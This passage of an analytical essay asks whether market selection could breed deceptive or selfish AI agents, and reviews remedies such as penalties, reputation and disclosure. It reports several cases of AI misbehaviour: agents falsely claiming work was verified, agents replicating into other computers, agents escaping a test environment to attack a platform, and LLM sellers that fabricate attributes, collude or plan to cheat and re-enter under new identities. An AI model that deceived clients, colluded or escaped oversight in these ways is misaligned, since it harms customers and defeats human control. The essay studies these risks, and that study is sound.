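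Boudry and Friederich expect that the opacity of AI may return engineers to the trial and error of early plant breeders, whose crops, such as potatoes, sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. They think this still wouldn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. That may be right, but the potato illustrates a different danger, because crops could become poisonous even though breeders chose every plant.

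Darwin's category of unconscious selection falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection. He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals or plants and change the breed without planning to. Operators who copy the best-rated listing without knowing what its prompt leaves out are doing something close to this. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's category, but their argument relies mainly on the contrast between deliberate breeding and blind natural selection.

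### Do more selectors make people safer?

Nobody controls the whole supply of AI agents. According to passages Boudry quotes from *Evolvable AI*, models with published weights are easy to copy and modify, and many users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which versions spread. A firm may select for docility, but a platform that later uses its model may select for engagement or for evading filters, and so bring back traits the firm removed.

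Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and breeds, and a similar variety of tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type. This argument holds for traits that people can see and on which their tastes differ. But if all clients like low prices and none can tell whether an agent checked the receipts, they will all favour an agent that skips the check to charge less, however much their other tastes differ.

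When someone breeds agents to be addictive or to attack, Boudry attributes the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. This is fair for deliberate misuse, but it doesn't cover the token market or the bookkeeping agents, where nobody intended the harm.

*Evolvable AI* also objects that developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets people control it. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or coat colour, which had no effect on their ability to control the animals. Boudry answers that chess computers now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This example is weaker than it looks because, as he and Friederich point out, a chess program has no information about what it is or how people trained it, whereas developers have strong commercial reasons to build agents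 that do have that information.

### Deception without a motive

An agent that understood how people select agents could hide its bad traits until it had been selected. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent might do this, but call the argument nearly circular, because an agent needs selfish aims before it has a reason to hide them. They add that the deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

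Circularity is a good objection to stories about scheming agents, but it does not apply to false statements made without a motive, such as the bookkeeping agent's "All entries verified."

Boudry argues that a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring because the markings fool birds, but a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is roughly true of the weights of a large commercial model, because a single false answer has almost no influence on what its developer builds next. The argument is less convincing for an agent that consists of a model plus a prompt. If operators copy the prompts that win contracts, and prompts that lead agents to mislead clients win more of them, then those prompts spread because they cause deception.

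Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Boudry gives a reasonable standard for answering it. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations in the environment where people actually select them, and their deceptiveness would have to be heritable. The Bidding Arena, where nobody copied the winners, does not meet this standard.

### Variation among deployed agents

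Of the three conditions, variation is the easiest to document. Developers change their agents' prompts all the time, as Anthropic did with a short-lived length limit for its coding assistant. Agents can also produce variants themselves. Rana and Singh cite a 2026 system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a single uninterrupted run.

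Most of this variation is deliberate. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether AI "mutations" would be copying errors or deliberate changes. Copying errors in living cells are rare, at most about one per ten billion DNA letters per generation, and have no aim, whereas someone who rewrites a prompt is usually trying to fix something. Deliberate changes can improve a population faster by whatever standard the editors use, but they offer little protection against faults the editors cannot see.

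### Heredity among deployed agents

Software can be copied perfectly, so it is easy to make an agent's successor resemble it. Hendrycks stresses that evolution does not need copying, only some similarity between one version and the next. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly have heredity, because each new one starts from the code of an older one. An agent in Continual Harness that keeps its own improvements has memory but not heredity until somebody starts other agents from its files. Those agents would then inherit what it learned during its life, which animals cannot pass on through their genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the warning in *Evolvable AI*, lists this kind of inheritance as one reason why AI could evolve faster than organisms.

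Some agents can also copy themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025), whose AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and Air and colleagues (2026), whose models broke into other computers and installed copies there. Müller and colleagues add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Copying shows that an agent can reproduce, but natural selection can't act on copies that are all identical. According to Boudry and Friederich, the same is true of most computer viruses.

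A harmful instruction can still multiply when traits pass between competing agents, although some argue that this kind of copying weakens natural selection by making it harder to say which agent descends from which. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to their neighbours in this way, and resistance spreads faster as a result. A prompt fragment that many operators copy from one another could likewise reach agents that have nothing else in common.

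Heredity is probably weakest when developers replace the underlying model. An old prompt may produce different behaviour on a new model, so operators can copy the prompt exactly without copying what made the agent successful. Researchers could fairly easily measure how much behaviour persists by running the same prompts on successive models.

### Differential propagation among deployed agents

People adopt some AI products and abandon others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for Google Chrome because they kept running into errors and broken pages, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome. The example shows that selection operates on software and that it can favour quality when users can see it.

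There is also evidence of selection against bad behaviour in AI. Boudry observes that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it, and he cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment. Anthropic's quick withdrawal of its length limit is another example. Somebody found the problem in each of these cases, so they are not evidence about what happens to faults that nobody finds. Better scores on alignment tests have the same limitation.

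Data on what gets copied could settle the matter. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, shows what to look for:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its copies. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change during copying.

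Suppose 40 of 100 bookkeeping agents skip checking the receipts. These careless agents leave an average of 1.3 copies each and the careful ones 0.8, so the next generation also has 100 agents. Selection raises the careless share by 12 percentage points, from 40% to 52%. If operators who reword the prompts happen to restore the check in a tenth of the careless copies, the second term is −5.2 points and the share ends at 46.8%. If they restored it in more than 23% of those copies, the careless share would fall below 40% even though careless agents still left more copies than careful ones.

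The equation has no term for who does the selecting, so it applies equally to lions, dogs and prompts. Hendrycks can therefore treat all three alike, but for the same reason the equation alone cannot settle his dispute with Boudry. The sign of the first term depends on what the people who copy agents can see.

Filling in these numbers for a real marketplace would require records of which agent came from which, how many copies each left, and how each performed in a later audit. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and model merges. They also propose that assessors check each deployment for a complete evolutionary loop, which includes the ability to start new agents and access to the outside world. They do not survey existing systems, and neither the reply by Müller and colleagues nor Boudry's essays contain such counts,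 so whether harmful variants are outcopying harmless ones in the market is still a matter of conjecture.

Dramatic incidents are a poor substitute for such data. Two commenters on Boudry's essay mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a system of OpenAI agents that had escaped from an isolated test environment. One took it as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The attack does show that agents can get past limits on where they act. But selection requires that some variants leave more copies than others and that those copies inherit the traits responsible. Agents can exchange messages and attack a target together without either condition being met.

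### If agents begin to copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that an ecosystem of self-copying agents would be dangerous. Boudry also thinks it is plausible that some AI systems will eventually "go feral", by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

Removing them could then leave a more resistant population. *Evolvable AI* compares this to antibiotics, since any control that is not completely effective favours the variants that resist it. Suppose a clean-up tool deletes 99% of ordinary agents but only 90% of a resistant variant that starts as one agent in a thousand. If resistance is heritable and all survivors multiply equally fast between clean-ups, the resistant share rises to 1% after the first clean-up, 9% after the second and 50% after the third.

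Boudry accepts that natural selection could act on AI agents but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He points out that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades, including some that alter their own code, without either side winning for good. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and docile AI systems could help to hunt feral ones. He may be right, but he and Friederich write that most computer viruses do not vary when they copy themselves. If so, viruses are a limited precedent. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that highly intelligent agents would submit to blind selection, since they could plan their own successors. Hendrycks's argument would then not apply to such agents, but that would not make them any safer.

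The two sides still disagree most about how soon this could happen. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should not wait for certainty. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the benefits lost, and blames it for harmful delays to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Even so, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and his co-authors want to go further. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they call for centralised human control over all reproduction of AI systems. Such control would rule out an ecosystem of self-copying agents, but whoever exercised it would still have to find the faults that customers cannot see.

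## What makes honest and useful agents the ones that survive?

Choosing which agents to copy favours honest ones only if someone can tell which agents are honest. Most remedies therefore try to make dishonesty easier to detect or less profitable, so that operators who copy successful agents end up copying honest ones. Several remedies have worked in simulated markets, but few experiments have tested one while also selecting which agents are copied.

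### More checks or larger penalties

If F is the penalty for an exposed cheat, honesty spreads in the sellers' market when d(10x + F) > 3, which means the honest share x must be above a tipping point of 0.3/d − F/10.

| Detection probability d | Penalty F | Honest share above which honesty spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 | above 12 | any share above zero |

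Doubling the detection probability helps slightly more than doubling the penalty, but extra checks cost money on every sale and a larger penalty does not. It is tempting, then, to check rarely and punish heavily. This fails if cheats have no money to pay with, or if the checks make too many mistakes. Suppose they wrongly expose honest agents with probability e. The condition becomes

(d − e)(10x + F) > 3

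With d = 0.25 and a penalty of 10, an error rate of 5% raises the tipping point from 20% to 50%. If checks flag honest agents as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough to give honest agents an advantage.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), strict enforcement worked in simulated markets for expert services such as repairs. Four GPT-5.1 experts competed for four GPT-5.1 customers, each with a big or a small problem that only the experts could diagnose. A costly treatment solved both kinds, and a cheap one solved only small problems. Without any rules, customers in one-off markets stayed away from experts that had no instruction to care about them. When experts had to solve the problem, every customer took part and nobody received too little treatment, although many experts still charged the high price for the cheap treatment. But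 the software prevented experts from breaking the rule, so the result shows what perfect liability would achieve without showing how to prove negligence.

Making the treatment visible helped much less. In theory, customers can work out which treatment an expert prefers by comparing the expert's profit on each, but the GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices. Over 16 rounds with default experts, requiring prices to match the treatment provided reduced the market's total income from $322 to $242 when customers could recognise individual experts, and from $234 to $129 when they could not.

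### Penalties based on complaints

A platform often cannot check a seller's claims and sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this case and tested it on four older models that wrote product listings. Instructions to be honest did little. Under pressure to win sales, 43% to 93% of the attributes that merchants added were false, depending on the model and the wording. Advice to be honest had a similarly limited effect in the Bidding Arena.

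The penalty lowers a merchant's reputation, and therefore its sales, only when the complaint rate exceeds a threshold. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, for example, the threshold might be 7.5%. The penalty is heavier for highly rated merchants because buyers examine their claims less closely. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a threshold.

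Lost sales alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They fabricated less only when a drop in reputation also triggered a note telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. Once they had a memory of that lesson, their fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty and report that a neutral note at the same moments had no effect. But they never gave the effective note to merchants that faced no penalty, so the note's wording, rather than the penalty, may explain part of the change.

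Selection might make the note unnecessary. If the penalty costs dishonest merchants enough sales, operators will copy the honest ones, whether or not any merchant understands why it lost business. The study did not test this, because nobody copied or removed merchants.

The method depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied buyers complain. A merchant that misleads 10% of its buyers then draws complaints from 0.3 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 7.5% of them, which is exactly the threshold, so it isn't penalized. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complain, a merchant can mislead every buyer without penalty. Misled clients of the bookkeeping agents would complain at a similarly low rate. The method is also untested against merchants that collude, for instance by filing false complaints against a rival.

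### Reputation and persistent identity

Losing its reputation penalizes an agent for cheating only if the agent cannot easily start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either work for a fee or steal what customers have entrusted to it and return with a new identity. A better and longer record brings in more business, which makes the record more valuable to keep but also gives the agent more to steal.

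Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of its customers' money per period and charges a 5% fee. It could steal 80% of the money and then pay $100 to set up a new identity. Stealing would bring in $700 after that expense, while a period of honest work brings in $50. The agent gains by stealing unless starting over would cost it more than $650 in future income, or 13 periods of fees. An agent that handled only $100 would lose $20 by stealing, because it would take $80 and pay $100 for the new identity. Reputation may therefore keep small agents honest but fail with the large ones, which can do the most damage.

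One way to deter theft is to require agents to deposit a stake proportional to the money they handle, which they forfeit if they steal. If tying up money costs 2% of the deposit per period, the stake must be at least about 66% of the money handled to make stealing no more profitable than one period of honest work. Holding that stake would cost an honest agent more than a quarter of its fees. Smaller stakes are enough if agents value their future business. Still, in the model of Gatta and colleagues, protection against theft can make honest work less profitable.

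ERC-8004, a standard for agent commerce proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, gives each agent a lasting public record of identity and feedback. Nothing ties that record to a verified person or firm, so an operator can abandon it and start again with a new one. Requiring verified owners would make this harder, but it would also make entry harder for small operators. Verification also would not stop an operator from keeping a well-rated name while switching to a cheaper model or a worse prompt.

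Language models seem to recognise these opportunities. When Lei and colleagues questioned their GPT-4o sellers in markets that had only ratings, all the sellers planned to exploit the final rounds, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have prompted some of these plans, but human sellers do something similar. In a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited by Lei and colleagues, negative feedback for sellers rose by 44% before they left eBay.

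Buyers also have to use reputations properly. In the repair markets of Erlei and Meub, letting customers recognise experts they had used before raised the customers' total income from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal. But when the experts were instructed to maximise their own profit, it lowered the total from $160 to $55, far below the $102 customers would have had by staying out of the market. Customers kept returning to experts that cheated them because the prices were low. The experiment had no public ratings, which might have worked better.

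### Why honest sellers might reveal everything

Buyers may not need to punish false claims if sellers can prove true ones. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the ability to provide proof can be enough to make sellers reveal all their hidden information, which economists call unravelling. Suppose five sellers offer buyers agents worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each can prove its agent's value for free. Buyers pay a seller who stays silent the average value of all the silent sellers' agents.

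1. If all five stay silent, each gets 6. The seller of the best agent can get 10 by proving its value, so it does.
2. The average among the silent sellers drops to 5, so the seller whose agent is worth 8 reveals it.
3. The average drops to 4, and the seller whose agent is worth 6 does the same.
4. The average drops to 3, and the seller whose agent is worth 4 follows.
5. Only the seller of the worst agent is left, and buyers know that silence means a value of 2.

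In Akerlof's market, falling averages drove good sellers away. Here they make good sellers reveal themselves, and no law has to force them.

If buyers cannot verify the claims, the first step fails, because every seller claims a value of 10 and buyers ignore them all. Costly proof stops the process partway. If proof costs 2.5, the top two sellers still provide it, but the seller whose agent is worth 6 would keep only 3.5 after paying for proof and can get 4 by staying silent. Buyers' doubt about who can provide proof also protects bad sellers. If half the sellers at each quality level have no way to get a certificate, a silent seller earns about 5.1, and sellers whose agents are worth 2 or 4 can hide among those who cannot get one.

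Being able to prove something may even be a disadvantage. A buyer's agent that can prove its client would pay up to $1,000 may be pressured to reveal this and then have to pay that much. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which the other side would use the information to leave the discloser no better off than if it had walked away. In some equilibria, the discloser is worse off than if it had no proof.

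Independent testing can supply proof, but not if the operator chooses which results to publish. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a test has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who commits to one public test but can secretly run others and reveal only the results it likes. If selective disclosure could help the sender, and the audience is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender could run, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to the public test alone. Honest operators would therefore benefit from a register that lists every test before it starts. A certificate must also apply to the agent's current model and prompt.

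### Agents that can read each other's code

Sometimes one fact cannot be revealed without another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries in dispute over territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. Unravelling fails because a strong country refuses inspection, even though it could prove its strength. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, they go to war.

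Software agents might avoid this by making disclosure conditional on each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how such conditions can produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by changing its program. DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information:

1. Each agent submits a program that specifies what it will reveal and do, depending on the other programs.
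2. If all the programs follow the agreed plan, they reveal their private information to each other and carry out the plan.
3. If one program differs, the others reveal nothing to it and switch to actions that limit what it can earn.

The second country could then admit inspectors only if the first country's program rules out an attack and accepts a fair settlement. According to their theorem, agents can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each agent at least what it could secure against such punishment. The theorem does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's result because their traders can lie about their valuations, while anything these agents disclose must be true.

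The theorem shows that efficient outcomes are possible, but not that agents will choose them, because many wasteful outcomes also meet the condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Even full access to a language model's weights and prompt would not let another agent reliably predict what the model will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites Kovarik and colleagues, who found that agents able to simulate each other can end up worse off, because simulation makes new threats possible.

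Transparency can also help agents collude. Two sellers could submit programs that each keep prices high only if the other does, forming a cartel even if they never meet again. Under the theorem, this is a success for the sellers because customers are not players in the game. Less transparent agents can collude too, as Tian's sellers did, although Keppo and colleagues found that unequal price data weakened collusion. A platform that wants honest trade without cartels might show buyers quality records but hide sellers' pricing plans from competitors.

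### When more information makes the outcome worse

Sharing information can reduce the gains from trade even when all of it is true. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, each playing against copies of itself, and varied what the agents knew about each other. Every agent was told to maximise its own gains.

| Market | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
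|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap two resources | Own values | Which resource the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| Buyer and seller haggle over one item | Own value or cost, and the range of possible values | Whether any price would benefit both | Exact value and cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers submit one price each | Own value or cost | Rankings by value and cost | All exact values and costs |

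The next table shows how results changed when agents moved from coarse to full information. The trade and auction figures are percentages of the maximum possible gains. The haggling score is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36.

| Model | Trade | Haggling, six messages | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Lower |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
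| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Higher | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower | Higher | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Lower | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

An example based on the study's values shows how full information can reduce the total gains from trade. Agent A has three spare units of X and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B has three spare units of Y and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. Swapping all three units gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 270, for a total of 300. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain by giving three units of Y for one unit of X. In that trade A gains 120 and B gains 80, so A does better by 90 but the total falls by a third. If A knew only how B ranked the goods, it could not tell that B would accept. With GPT-6 Sol, in markets where the second agent had the better opportunity for such a trade, full information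 raised that agent's gains by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5.

In the auctions, full information led sellers to ask for more and, with nearly every model, buyers to offer less. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but more bids fell below the asking prices. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models. Private information cannot explain these failures, because every agent knew everyone's valuation. Two traders who know the valuations can still fail to settle on one of many acceptable prices, and these traders had only one attempt.

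Haggling improved for seven models. With Grok 4.7, full information raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 80% to 100%, but whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. Secrecy also has drawbacks. In one negotiation where the agents had the least information, a seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely claimed that 25 was below its cost, then refused 26, a price that would have benefited both sides.

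Exact values became more useful as trades grew more complicated. With ten resources instead of two, full information improved the outcome for nine models, and GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact values to a mediator that proposed a trade for both agents to accept or reject. With four models, the mediated trades came close to the maximum, although the same models did better with coarse information than with exact values when they negotiated directly. The mediator also had a different goal, to maximise the total, so its knowledge alone may not explain the result.

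Giving exact information to only one side did not consistently help that side. In two-message haggling, an informed seller gained with all ten models when the seller moved first, but did not gain with nine of them when the buyer moved first. This partly agrees with the grocery negotiations, where the informed side did worse with every model.

The study used small, artificial markets and did not repeat each negotiation to measure how much a model's responses vary. It also didn't test selection. But in the example above, an operator selecting for the highest earnings would choose the A that earned 120 over the A that earned 30. Full disclosure could therefore help aggressive agents spread even when nobody lies.

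### Changing the rules of selection

The remaining proposals change which agents get copied. One is to reward every trait that matters. This has not been tested in the arithmetic markets, but their averages suggest that a thorough agent would earn more than a silent one in the token market if each correct answer earned an extra 337 units. The main objection is that designers can reward only traits they know about and can measure. Chicken breeders who selected for egg production had little reason to measure pecking until it became a problem.

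A second proposal is to judge agents by absolute results, for instance by keeping every agent that meets a fixed standard. A false complaint against a rival can help the filer if selection depends on who is ahead, but under a fixed standard it only hurts the filer. The support for this is theoretical. The arithmetic markets combined the two rules, using an absolute test to decide which agents stayed and a relative one to decide which were copied. A drawback of absolute standards is that colluding sellers all earn well and survive, whereas selection on relative profit would favour the one that undercuts the others.

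Training agents with varied partners might keep them from learning habits that work against only one kind of opponent. Erdogan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with full information when it traded with copies of itself in auctions, but every pairing of it with another model did worse. This shows why variety matters in testing, but not that varied training would help. Gullible partners could even teach an agent that lying works, so the mix would need partners that check claims and refuse to deal with cheats.

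Finally, people could control the copying itself, as Müller and colleagues propose. Suppose, as in the earlier bookkeeping example, that careless agents leave 1.3 copies each and careful ones leave 0.8. A platform that screens new listings would have to reject more than 38% of the careless agents' copies to make their share fall. The platform would also have to know which omission to look for, and operators could still copy prompts elsewhere.
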